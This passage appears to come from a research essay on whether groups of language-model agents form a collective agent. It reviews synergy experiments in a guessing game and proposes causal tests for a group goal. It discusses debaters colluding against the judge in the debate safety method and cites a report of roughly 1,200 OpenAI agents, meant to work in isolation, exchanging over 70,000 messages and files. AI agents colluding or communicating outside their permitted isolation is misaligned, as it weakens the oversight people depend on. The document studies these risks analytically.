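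He found evidence of synergy in all three conditions, but mainly when the groups were analysed together. On the test based on total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. But the combined result was highly significant, and the finding held under several other ways of estimating the information.

The prompts changed how the groups coordinated. Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. The guesses of three agents together gave reliable information about the group's next error only with that instruction. Even then, three agents gave almost no more information than the best pair among them, so the coordination came mainly from pairs.

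Better coordination did not clearly produce better results. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, though groups with more of both did better. Evidence that the instruction improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 had success rates similar to GPT-4.1's and also showed strong evidence of synergy. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between overshooting and undershooting, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning.

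Riedl used one task, and some of his measures could detect synergy only between pairs. He also warns that simple systems can have synergy, so it does not imply sophisticated thought. A more important limit for collective agency is that synergy measures how the parts' behaviour fits together and does not identify a goal; the two coins and the light have synergy but no goal. A country under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting acts like one agent because of how the rule combines its citizens' preferences, and the test does not require synergy between the citizens.

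The guessing game could test whether the group has a goal. Halfway through, an experimenter could start counting one agent's number twice without telling the group. If the total still reached the target as reliably as before, the group would be correcting for a change in how its actions affected the result. The experimenter could then reward a different total and see whether the group moved towards it. The experimenter would also need to compare the group with ten agents that each followed a simple rule, such as lowering the guess whenever the total was too high, because such rules might correct the error too.

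### What a test on language models would require

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest several uses for their test on language models but have not applied it to any. One suggestion concerns debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method depends on the debaters being opponents. If they colluded, they might form a collective agent with an aim other than helping the judge. In principle, a result such as Proposition 16 could rule this out, but developers who trained the debaters against each other could not assume that the two models' policies were independent.

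Other obstacles are practical. The framework describes systems in equilibrium, but agents that learn together may keep cycling through policies. It can accommodate imperfect rationality, but a researcher has to specify what kind. Measures of how fully a single model uses its abilities could help distinguish a group that lacks a goal from one that pursues its goal badly.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (summarised in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*). This much communication makes it more plausible that the agents formed a collective agent, but it isn't enough to show that they did, because traders in a market also communicate constantly while each pursues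 their own profit.

To apply the causal test to that case, researchers would need to know what each agent could observe, what it was trying to achieve and how training had linked its policy to the others'. They would also need to propose a group goal specific enough that its predictions could be shown to be wrong. They could then run copies of the system in a closed simulation and change how joint work affected each agent's own score. If agents helped one another only when it improved their own scores, a model of separate agents would predict their behaviour. The single-agent model would be much better supported if the agents kept adjusting their work to bring about the same group outcome even when this lowered their own scores, and continued to do so after the researchers replaced some of them.
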